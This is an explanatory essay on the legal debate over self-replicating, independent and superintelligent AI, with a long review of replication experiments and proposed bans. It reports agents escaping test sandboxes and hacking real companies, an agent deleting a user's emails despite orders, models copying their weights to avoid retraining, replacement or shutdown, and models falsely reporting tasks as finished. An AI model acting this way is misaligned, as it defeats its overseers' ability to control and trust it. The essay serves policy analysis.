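# Should the law prepare for self-replicating, independent, superintelligent AI? The case that it is too early, and the replies

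## What the dispute is about

Anticipatory law means rules written for capabilities or situations that do not yet exist or are only starting to appear. In artificial intelligence (AI), most of the argument is about systems that copy themselves, systems that act without anyone directing them, and systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work (superintelligence). Some lawmakers want rules for such systems now, and a few want to ban building them. Others think this is premature and prefer operator-focused law, which places duties and liability on the people and companies that build, sell and run today's systems. In September 2026, members of both the US Congress and the UK Parliament put forward bills to ban superintelligence outright.

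### Three separate properties

An AI could be self-replicating, independent or superintelligent without being the other two. In public debate, people tend to treat the three possibilities as one, as if a sufficiently intelligent machine would also escape and copy itself.

Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. The copy has to include the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Copying takes very little intelligence. A computer worm is a small program that spreads from machine to machine through security holes. On a closed laboratory network, a worm copies itself but isn't independent, because its owner can switch it off at any time. On the open internet, the same worm soon spreads beyond its author's control, as the graduate student Robert Morris found in 1988, so copying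 and independence often occur together. Researchers have tested in closed experiments whether AI models can replicate.

An independent AI keeps running and acting even though no person or organisation directs it or can readily stop it. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes a brief, small-scale example in which a safety director at Meta watched her own AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer) delete her emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. The agent did not copy itself and was not superintelligent.

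In a larger and less clear-cut case in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their test. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that no human knew of or approved the intrusion, but that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers. Somebody could have stopped the agents by unplugging the machines. Ball calls them "rogue" but not "sovereign", and by the definition above they were only half independent.

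Superintelligence generally means AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though legal definitions differ. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, argues that such a system would "sit there waiting for some input". Nobody can yet test that claim on a superintelligence, but narrower systems fit it. A chess program that beats every living player makes no move until someone starts a game. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport makes the same observation about a range of powerful systems, including Tesla's self-driving software, that perform at human or superhuman level without anyone fearing that they will go rogue.

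An argument about one of these properties may not settle the others. Kaplan objects in his subtitle that superintelligence does not exist, but much of his case is that computers have no goals of their own, which is a claim about independence. He could accept that superintelligence exists and still make that claim. Ball's worry does not depend on superintelligence. He uses a list by the computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors of four traits that make an AI "self-sovereign": deciding for itself what to do, buying its own computing power, moving its weights between providers, and adapting its behaviour and tools. The list does not include outperforming people, and Ball thinks today's leading systems may already have all four traits.

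The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft by ControlAI, the British campaign group behind the UK proposal, uses "independently" to describe what an AI can do with little human help, which is a much lower bar than being outside anyone's control. Under the draft, an AI has a capability independently when human involvement in using it is nominal, amounts to supplying resources and access at the system's direction, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control over the steps. A company could own such a system, monitor it constantly and be able to shut it down.

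### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct it, correct it or shut it down. Early writing on AI safety mostly assumed that a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not, in which case humanity's existence is at risk. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control from open sources, argues that this view is too coarse. Taken literally, it covers both a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources worldwide, though these are different problems and need different responses.

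Bollinger and colleagues therefore take up a graded scale that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, developed at the research organisation Apollo Research. It sorts events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees come out of this:

- Deviation: events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain, and whose cost stays below the level at which US agencies speak of a national event.
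- Bounded loss of control: events that cause great damage or suffering and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: events of the utmost severity that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are rough. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on the two axes and used economic impact as a proxy for both, so the scale is more useful for sorting discussions than for measuring anything.

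Deviations are easy to find. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The Hugging Face break-in also counts as a deviation if judged by its outcome, since the company detected the intrusion and both firms patched the flaws.

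*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the scale's three degrees as combinations: low severity with low persistence, high severity with low persistence, and high severity with high persistence. The scale omits low severity with high persistence. A self-replicating, independent AI of modest ability might fit that description if nobody managed to remove it and it did only a little harm on any given day. A legislature that adopted the scale unchanged would have no category for such a program.

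Loss of control could also be gradual. Bollinger and colleagues report the view of Jan Kulveit and his co-authors that people could lose their influence over society as AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, without any system ever seizing power.

Whether loss of control has already happened therefore depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments back, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and none of the incidents above comes close to that. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* considers only whether developers can still reliably predict or steer the system. A US bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes any AI that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which probably covers the gym booking. Stix and colleagues worry that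 loose definitions will produce false alarms, which will convince people that the serious cases are fantasy. That seems right, and it gives both camps a reason to keep the grades separate.

### Five ways for law to anticipate

A law can prepare for such systems in at least five ways, running roughly from weakest to strongest. The objection that it is too early means something different for each.

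The least a legal system can do is rely on general liability. Courts already decide who must pay for harm, and they could apply the same rules to harm from an AI that had escaped its operator's control. This is hard to call premature, because courts act only after the damage. Critics are more likely to object that liability comes too late or that there is nobody to sue. The University of Copenhagen's *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026) raised the second problem after the July escape: if agents can stay active by moving among hosts on the internet, it becomes unclear how to attribute liability for what they do.

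Duties to test and report come next. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a risk to assess and mitigate. Someone who calls these duties premature must mean that the tests do not yet measure the right thing, or that regulators will receive more trivial reports than they can handle. Both objections are about the state of measurement and require no view on whether superintelligence is possible.

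A more demanding kind of law attaches duties to a specific capability. The ControlAI draft lists four "precursor skills" as signs that superintelligence may be near: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against any material improvement in these skills. Critics who call this premature object that legislators are guessing which traits foreshadow superintelligence and may guess wrong. The rules could also cover many ordinary products, since security firms sell network owners the service of breaking into their own networks.

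Emergency plans settle in advance who does what if an AI system escapes human control. Stix and colleagues ask for plans that are wide-reaching and easy to enact. How strong a measure such a plan is depends on what it contains. A list of telephone numbers burdens no one, but a standing power to shut down data centres is a serious power to give any government. The objection is that planners cannot picture the emergency and will rehearse for the wrong one. This is a fair objection to detailed plans, but a weak reason to have no plan at all.

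An outright ban is the strongest form of legal preparation and the most open to the charge of being premature, because it gives up benefits before anyone knows what they would have been. Daniel Castro of the technology policy institute ITIF (2026) said the proposed US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would sacrifice benefits including faster medical breakthroughs, scientific progress, higher productivity and lower costs for families. Kaplan argues that an effective ban would have to stop all related research, because there is no clear test to tell superintelligence from the systems now on sale.

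Few people reject all five. Kaplan, among the firmest opponents of the ban, wants government-mandated standards and independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Ball thinks that self-sovereign AI is inevitable and opposes a total ban because he thinks it would push law-abiding agents into crime. It is therefore useful to ask a politician who says it is too early to legislate which law they mean.

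### The two positions

The case for waiting starts from the idea that AI is a technology like others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this idea its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. On this view, people design, pay for and switch on every system that does harm, so the law can address the harm by placing duties on those people. Supporters also argue that a statute about superintelligence would need a definition that nobody has, take up legislators' limited attention while existing systems injure people, and fix in law today's guesses about a changing technology. They can accept that superintelligence is possible and still favor waiting if they think a mistaken law would do more harm than a late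 one.

Those who want law now argue that an AI nobody can stop could do irreversible damage, so a law passed after the first case would be useless. Drafting, passing and staffing a new regime also takes years. They add that the warnings come from inside the industry. Sanders told reporters that if its leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, one member called for a commission on superintelligence, citing the British government's request in 1982 that the philosopher Mary Warnock examine human embryology, long before much of it was possible. The precedent supports preparation more than prohibition, because a commission falls well short of a ban.

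### From 2016 to the bills of 2026

The mathematician Irving Good wrote in 1966 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Seth Baum (2016) described a field split into two camps. One held that work to prevent a catastrophe should begin at once because the potential harm was so large, even though superintelligent machines might be decades or centuries away. The other dismissed the fear as "speculative and premature" and preferred to deal with existing and near-future AI. Baum quoted Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who considered the subject at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", such as racial and gender bias in automated systems. Baum thought some measures could serve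 both camps. In his account, both assumed that existing AI was nowhere near superintelligence.

In 2023 political leaders began to talk about superintelligent AI. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, noted that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had spoken of the threat of "superintelligent" AI, that President Joe Biden had mentioned a meeting about whether AI could overtake human thinking, and that the topic had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. He judged the claims "speculative and technically disputed" and feared that they would draw resources from more certain problems. His point about scarce political attention does not depend on his example of self-driving cars, which is now dated. He cited them as a huge investment that had yet to pay off, but by 2026 Kaplan, who is on the same side of the argument, could mention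 that his Tesla drives him to the grocery store.

By the end of 2025 a British technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, was telling Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that its possibility "must be taken seriously", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. The Hugging Face break-in came later, and Sanders referred to it in his announcement on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which put the number of agents at over a thousand. Kaplan had drawn the opposite lesson from it, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set a hacking task, and the system finished the task and reported its results.

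Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. President Donald Trump had that week repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026) and had described superintelligence as a race that the United States was winning. The ban also divided campaigners for AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

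In London, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced his bill on 8 September. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter supporting it. The government declined to back the bill, and bills from members outside the government very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) noted in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were nevertheless exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

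Six days after introducing the ban, Sobel published a report as chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator, protections across the whole supply chain, and a right for people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them. The ban and the report belong to different camps in Baum's 2016 scheme.

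## What AI systems can already do without people

Replication is the easiest of the three properties to test, because researchers can put a model in a closed network, tell it to copy itself and count the copies. Five research groups tested replication, or the skills it requires, between March 2025 and October 2026, and later models did far better than earlier ones. Every group made the task easier than it would be on the open internet, and much of the disagreement about the results concerns how much those simplifications matter. There is less evidence on independence, because it depends on what a model does when nobody has told it to spread.

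### Testing the skills separately

*RepliBench*, an April 2025 set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four skills that an AI would need in order to spread across the internet by itself. The AI would have to obtain its own weights, which a developer normally guards, set itself up on new computers, find money or computing power to run the copies, and keep its access while avoiding recapture. AISI's announcement lists 20 families of tasks with 86 individual tasks in all, although its text gives the number as 65. The tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider and getting past a simple identity check.

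AISI tested seven leading models, and none could do all the tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a generous measure, because a model that succeeds at a task 7% of the time scores above 50% if its attempts are independent. The models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as renting computers of the right size or handling cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to build copies that would keep running.

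Some simplifications made the models look more capable than they were. The tests ran in a sealed environment, and AISI used imitations of payment processors and cloud companies where it could. The tests may also have understated the models' abilities in other ways, because some models reported finishing tasks they had never started, and some detected that they were in a simulation and then refused to continue.

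AISI concludes that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate on the internet, and that a developer can use this as evidence that the model is safe to release. It doesn't conclude that a model that passes every task can replicate, because the model might still fail at the whole job. A system that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time, for example, gets through all four only 41% of the time. A real attempt also involves work that no single task covers, such as noticing that an early step went wrong and going back to fix it.

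AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put success on its replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). AISI also reported that no model had tried to replicate spontaneously during its evaluations. Testing whether an AI could carry out the whole replication process would require a different kind of experiment.

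### Copying onto a computer the model can already use

In March 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 AI systems could copy themselves from start to finish, and found that 11 could (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The researchers gave each system ten tries and told it to replicate, but not how. They counted a try as a success only if the new copy was running separately and answered requests.

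All 32 systems were built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Pan and colleagues chose these models because a copy of such a system can keep running after the original is shut down. A system that relies on a model held on a company's servers can also copy its own control software, but both the original and the copy stop working when the company switches off the servers.

Larger models succeeded much more often. Developers measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in 10% of its tries. A model with 123 billion parameters succeeded in 70%.

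These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own flagship models on replication tasks and concluded that the risk was minimal, although those models ranked well above the Fudan team's on public scoreboards. Pan and colleagues suggest that differences in the software surrounding the models may explain some of the discrepancy. Outsiders can't check this because the companies published few details of their software.

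The task probably explains much of the result too. In the Fudan experiment, the system copied itself to a device it could already access. The original and the copy were in separate containers (walled-off compartments that behave like separate machines) on one physical server. The experiment mainly tested one of AISI's four skills, setting up on a new computer. The system did not have to steal its weights from a company or pay for anything, and nobody was trying to find and delete the copy.

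So the task was close to moving a working installation from one place to another, which language models do well. Pan and colleagues call self-replication a red line, and AI has now crossed it by their definition, but that definition is easy to meet. Someone could pack a language model inside an ordinary computer virus, and the result would copy itself without the model contributing anything. A law that defined self-replication this loosely would already cover software on people's laptops. The Fudan team did show that models anyone could download by January 2025 were able to work out the steps of their own installation and carry them out.

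### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, added the missing step by requiring its agents to break into another machine before copying anything to it. Air and colleagues ran more than 1,000 trials, most of them between two containers on one server. They counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model tested | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
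|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Another model's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Another model's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Another model's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Another model's | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
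| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Another model's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The best-known result is the jump from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later. The second figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%, but even 65% would be a big improvement.

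But Opus 4.6 copied a different model, not itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their Claude and GPT models on their own servers, so those models couldn't send their own weights anywhere. Palisade gave them the weights of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they installed those on the machine they had broken into. The 81% therefore measures how often a strong model can break in and install a weaker one. Air and colleagues treat it as an upper estimate of what open-weight models will manage once they catch up. The Qwen models did copy their own weights, and the best succeeded a third of the time.

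Self-replication would be harder for Opus 4.6 than for the less skilled Qwen, because Opus would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic's data centre and then find somewhere to run them. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some of the largest models probably have more than 5 trillion parameters. With the same number of bytes per parameter as Qwen, such a model would take up about five terabytes, and few computers outside a data centre could run it.

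Most of the progress from 6% to 81% came from models getting better at moving and installing a very large piece of software, a skill that ordinary customers also want from an AI model. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but moved the weights in only 8. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and moved the weights in all 35. Breaking in was easy because each target had a single, simple flaw, lacked the defences that companies normally put in front of a server, and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them.

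Palisade then tested whether a copy could make further copies. It rented one machine each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the smallest Qwen model one instruction on the Canadian machine. Without human help, the model broke into the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the machine in Finland, and the next copy to the one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it. They had prepared all the machines and arranged for each copy to find the next target under a known name.

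One successful chain shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In a more controlled series, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps are independent, a single attempt would get through all three about once in a thousand times. But a program on a stolen machine can keep trying, and it loses little each time it fails.

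Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to an AI system copying itself across the open internet is probably finding servers that are reachable, badly protected and able to run it, though they did not test this. Only a small fraction of servers have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, with enough memory.

Outside experts were calmer about the study than its authors and thought it too soon to panic, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The systems that Palisade's agents broke into were deliberately vulnerable, and the experts worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate existing hacking methods than about an AI going out of control on its own. Palisade's data fit that view well, since every agent in the study had been instructed to spread. Air and colleagues themselves list deliberate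 release by people as one of two dangers, and say that an AI acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers.

### A week on a network of 33 machines

A group led from the University of Toronto tested an AI-driven worm on a larger and more varied network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 releases of the worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each release ran for seven days without human intervention. On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

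An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods, so its victims can stop it by repairing the flaws those methods exploit. The Toronto worm worked out an approach for each machine it met. In the experiments, it exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. The WannaCry worm of 2017 disrupted the British health service through a flaw for which a repair had been available for months. An attacker that can act within days of a warning gives organisations much less time to make repairs.

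The experiment was easier than reality in some ways. The researchers gave every machine at least one common weakness and wrote elaborate software around the model to supply technical knowledge it lacked. But they also gave the worm no means of hiding and built in features to limit its spread, so an attacker might do better.

The average of 20 copies includes many that were incomplete. The model could run only on machines with a suitable GPU. On the others, the worm installed its control software and sent its queries to a machine that held the model. A statutory definition that counts only copies with the model weights would exclude much of the Toronto worm's spread, though the difference would matter little to the owner of an infected machine.

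While this evidence was growing, the leading companies were giving replication less weight in their own safety rules, as Air and colleagues document. Anthropic's policy at first required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate autonomously. The 2024 version made replication only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the capabilities that require those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The companies may have had good reasons, for instance that replication does little harm without other dangerous abilities. Still, a legislature that assumes the companies will treat self-replication as a stopping point would be relying on rules that have changed.

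### Small models on cheap devices

The need for expensive hardware is the most reassuring limit in the Palisade and Toronto experiments. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether this limit would last. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. No company controls where such models run, and no one could switch them all off from a central place.

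In one of the researchers' three main experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types. In another, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across them, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, so a 300-word answer would take about a quarter of an hour.

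The third experiment tested whether a worm placed on one cloud computer could reach seven others and set up a working model on each. All eight computers were set up to imitate Android devices. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. AISI had warned about this problem when it tested the parts of self-replication separately. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to overcome it around the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

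Nolan also reports that when small models left notes for the copies that came after them, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The models' weights did not change, so a population of identical, mediocre models could apparently get better at spreading just by keeping records.

The simplifications here were larger than in the earlier studies. The imitation devices had an entrance that required no login, so the worm didn't need to break in, and Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound for that reason. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2. As The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains, the model that directed the copying ran on a separate server the whole time. Unplugging that server would have stopped the spread. The experiments showed that small models can run on cheap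 devices and that a larger model can spread across imitations of them, but no system did both at once. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, thinks even this concedes too little. Nolan quotes his complaints that Anthropic's own testing software started the AI programs, that the programs were explicitly told to spread, and that the target machines were open to anyone. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to support its headline. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the same work as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what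 models can do.

Kurtzer is right about this experiment, but his objections are weaker against the research as a whole, because the other groups had already tested some of what he found missing. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm had to break into their targets, and in both cases open-weight models on the captured machines continued the attack. His complaint about the orders to spread applies to all of these experiments, but it is an argument about independence, and a worm can do just as much damage when its author ordered it to spread.

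*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), a feature for the technology site Engadget, concludes that the threat is "less novel than it seems". There are good reasons to agree. Self-copying programs have existed for decades, and NotPetya, a 2017 worm that used no AI, caused more than $10 billion of damage. An AI spreading across television boxes would be slow by comparison. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million in two months, provided that there were enough open devices and nobody intervened. The AI's ability to deal with devices its author had never seen would be new, and the Toronto results suggest that this would make repairing flaws one by one a weaker defence.

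The smallest models may not be reliable even at simple jobs. After reading the Anthropic study, Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that runs part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's test with a model far smaller than Anthropic's, but it fairly represents what the cheapest hardware could run in October 2026.

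### Acting without an instruction

Air and colleagues distinguish capability, which is whether a system can copy itself when it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. The word "self-replicating" blurs the two. The main results on replication concern only capability, because the researchers told the models to copy themselves. An independent AI in the full sense would also need some propensity to keep going when its operator wants it to stop, or at least an instruction that it kept obeying after everyone had lost the means to withdraw it.

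In several experiments, AI systems have copied themselves, or tried to, without being asked, usually after researchers gave them a strong reason to. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and his co-authors trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. In another experiment, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Pan and colleagues gave a system an unrelated job and let it discover that people intended to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself to finish the job. Pan and colleagues also report that systems avoided shutdown, but in that test the researchers had instructed the systems to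 do so.

A milder trigger may sometimes be enough to make an AI copy itself. In a study by Boxuan Zhang and co-authors that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a group of computers and came under operational pressure. Running extra copies of a program is a normal way to handle a heavy workload, so this behaviour need not involve any wish to survive. That might make it more of a problem, because a law aimed at machines that seek power would miss an AI that copied itself to handle its workload.

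AISI, however, saw no spontaneous escape attempts in its tests, even after models' ability rose sharply. When it published RepliBench, it had thought that a lack of ability might be the main thing preventing escapes, since models in experiments had already recognized that escaping human oversight could be useful. The absence of attempts is weak evidence against the idea that a capable model will try to escape as soon as it can, because some models notice when they are being tested, and a model with an ordinary task may have had no reason to leave. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have a lasting motivation to replicate. They expect that training models for longer and longer tasks could produce one, because an agent with a distant goal does better if it stays in operation.

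Outside the laboratory, the clearest cases are agents that did what they were told but went further than anyone intended. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real companies during hacking exercises in which they were supposed to find a hidden piece of information. The models had been told that they were in an isolated environment, but they had full access to the internet after what Anthropic called a miscommunication with the firm that ran the test network. Most of the safeguards were off, as is usual in such tests.

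The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other runs gave the models a similar opportunity. As in the July break-in at Hugging Face, nobody had chosen the victims. But the models were pursuing the task that people had set, and their weights stayed where Anthropic could switch them off.

The Toronto worm came closest to meeting the other half of the definition, which is that nobody can readily stop the system. Guan and colleagues let it run for a week on stolen computing power, with copies of the model on several machines, so removing any one of them would not have ended the outbreak. It also avoided a problem that had defeated the models in AISI's tests, which is that an AI that rents computers needs money and an account, and usually has to prove its identity. An AI that breaks into other people's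 computers needs none of these, so stricter identity checks at cloud companies would not stop it. The researchers could still end each trial whenever they liked because they owned the entire network, but nobody owns the entire internet.

### How much intelligence it takes

The replication experiments confirm that copying takes only modest intelligence. Pan and colleagues saw replication only in models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability in language models, and larger models succeeded more often. But models well behind the leaders of early 2025 passed that threshold. A year later, Palisade's best open-weight model matched GPT-5.4 despite being small enough to run on a single GPU.

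The Toronto group acknowledges that such models repeat attacks that have already failed, forget passwords they found earlier and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues got good results by building software that made up for these weaknesses, and they argue that the models could already make sound enough decisions and mainly lacked information. If so, testing a model without such software can badly underestimate what somebody could do with it. A regulator who tested a small open-weight model shortly after its release, found that it couldn't replicate and did no more tests might be wrong within months, even if nobody had changed the model.

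For the same reason, success at replication is poor evidence that superintelligence is near. A worm can spread through 20 badly protected machines while outperforming people at very little. The pace of improvement is more relevant. Air and colleagues cite a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, showing that the length of the tasks agents can complete by themselves has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year. Task length is only one dimension of ability, but an agent that can work alone for longer is more useful to its operator and gives people fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

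Copying is also different from self-improvement, a distinction that The Dispute Index draws in its account of the Anthropic dispute. A replicating model passes on the same weights with the same defects. The notes that Anthropic's small models left for their successors improved the results, but only within the limits of what the model could already do. In recursive self-improvement, an AI would do the research needed to produce a more capable AI, which would then do the same. A program could spread to a million television boxes without getting any closer to this, and none of the replication experiments tested it.

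| Property | Shown | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Open-weight models can break into weak, prepared targets and install working copies of themselves, which can repeat the process (Air and colleagues). An AI-driven worm reached 62% of a 33-machine network in a week, though many machines held no copy of the model (Guan and colleagues). | Spread across machines that researchers had not prepared; a small model completing the whole process on cheap household devices; a leading company's model stealing and running its own weights. |
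| Independence | Models have copied themselves unasked when an experiment gave them a strong reason, and agents in hacking tests have attacked real companies that nobody chose as targets (Tom's Hardware). A worm sustained itself for a week on stolen computing power in a closed network. | A lasting tendency to replicate without a prompt or trigger; an AI surviving on the internet while people tried to remove it. |
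| Superintelligence | Agents complete steadily longer tasks alone, and replication takes only modest general ability. | In these experiments, anything close to outperforming people at nearly all cognitive tasks, or an AI producing a more capable successor. |

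## The argument that people are always behind the machine

In nearly all of these experiments and incidents, the AI systems were working on tasks that people had set. This fits a common reason for thinking that a law on independent AI would be premature, which is that there is always a person to hold responsible. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems have no goals except those that people give them.
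2. Somebody therefore built, instructed or released any AI system that does harm.
3. Existing law can reach that person.
4. Lawmakers therefore don't need separate rules for AI that acts independently.

Jerry Kaplan's July 2026 essay in Persuasion is the clearest recent statement of the thinking behind this argument. He defends its first two steps, but he doesn't say existing law is enough, and he wants more regulation himself. A reader could accept everything Kaplan says about goals and still want new rules, because the conclusion also depends on what courts can do.

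### Goals and means

Kaplan argues that computers have no "intentions and goals independent of what they are instructed to do", and he sees no persuasive evidence that this will change. He thinks AI that improves itself could only get better at carrying out the goals people had given it. He would consider any other behavior a "bug", not a goal of the system's own. He also holds people responsible ("that's on us") if someone orders an AI to wipe out humanity and somehow gives it the means.

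But almost any behaviour can count as a bug. An agent that deletes its owner's emails against her orders has a bug, and so would an agent that moved to another computer to avoid being shut down. Kaplan may be right that neither agent wants anything, but then his claim is of little use for predicting what AI systems will do, which is what a legislature has to worry about.

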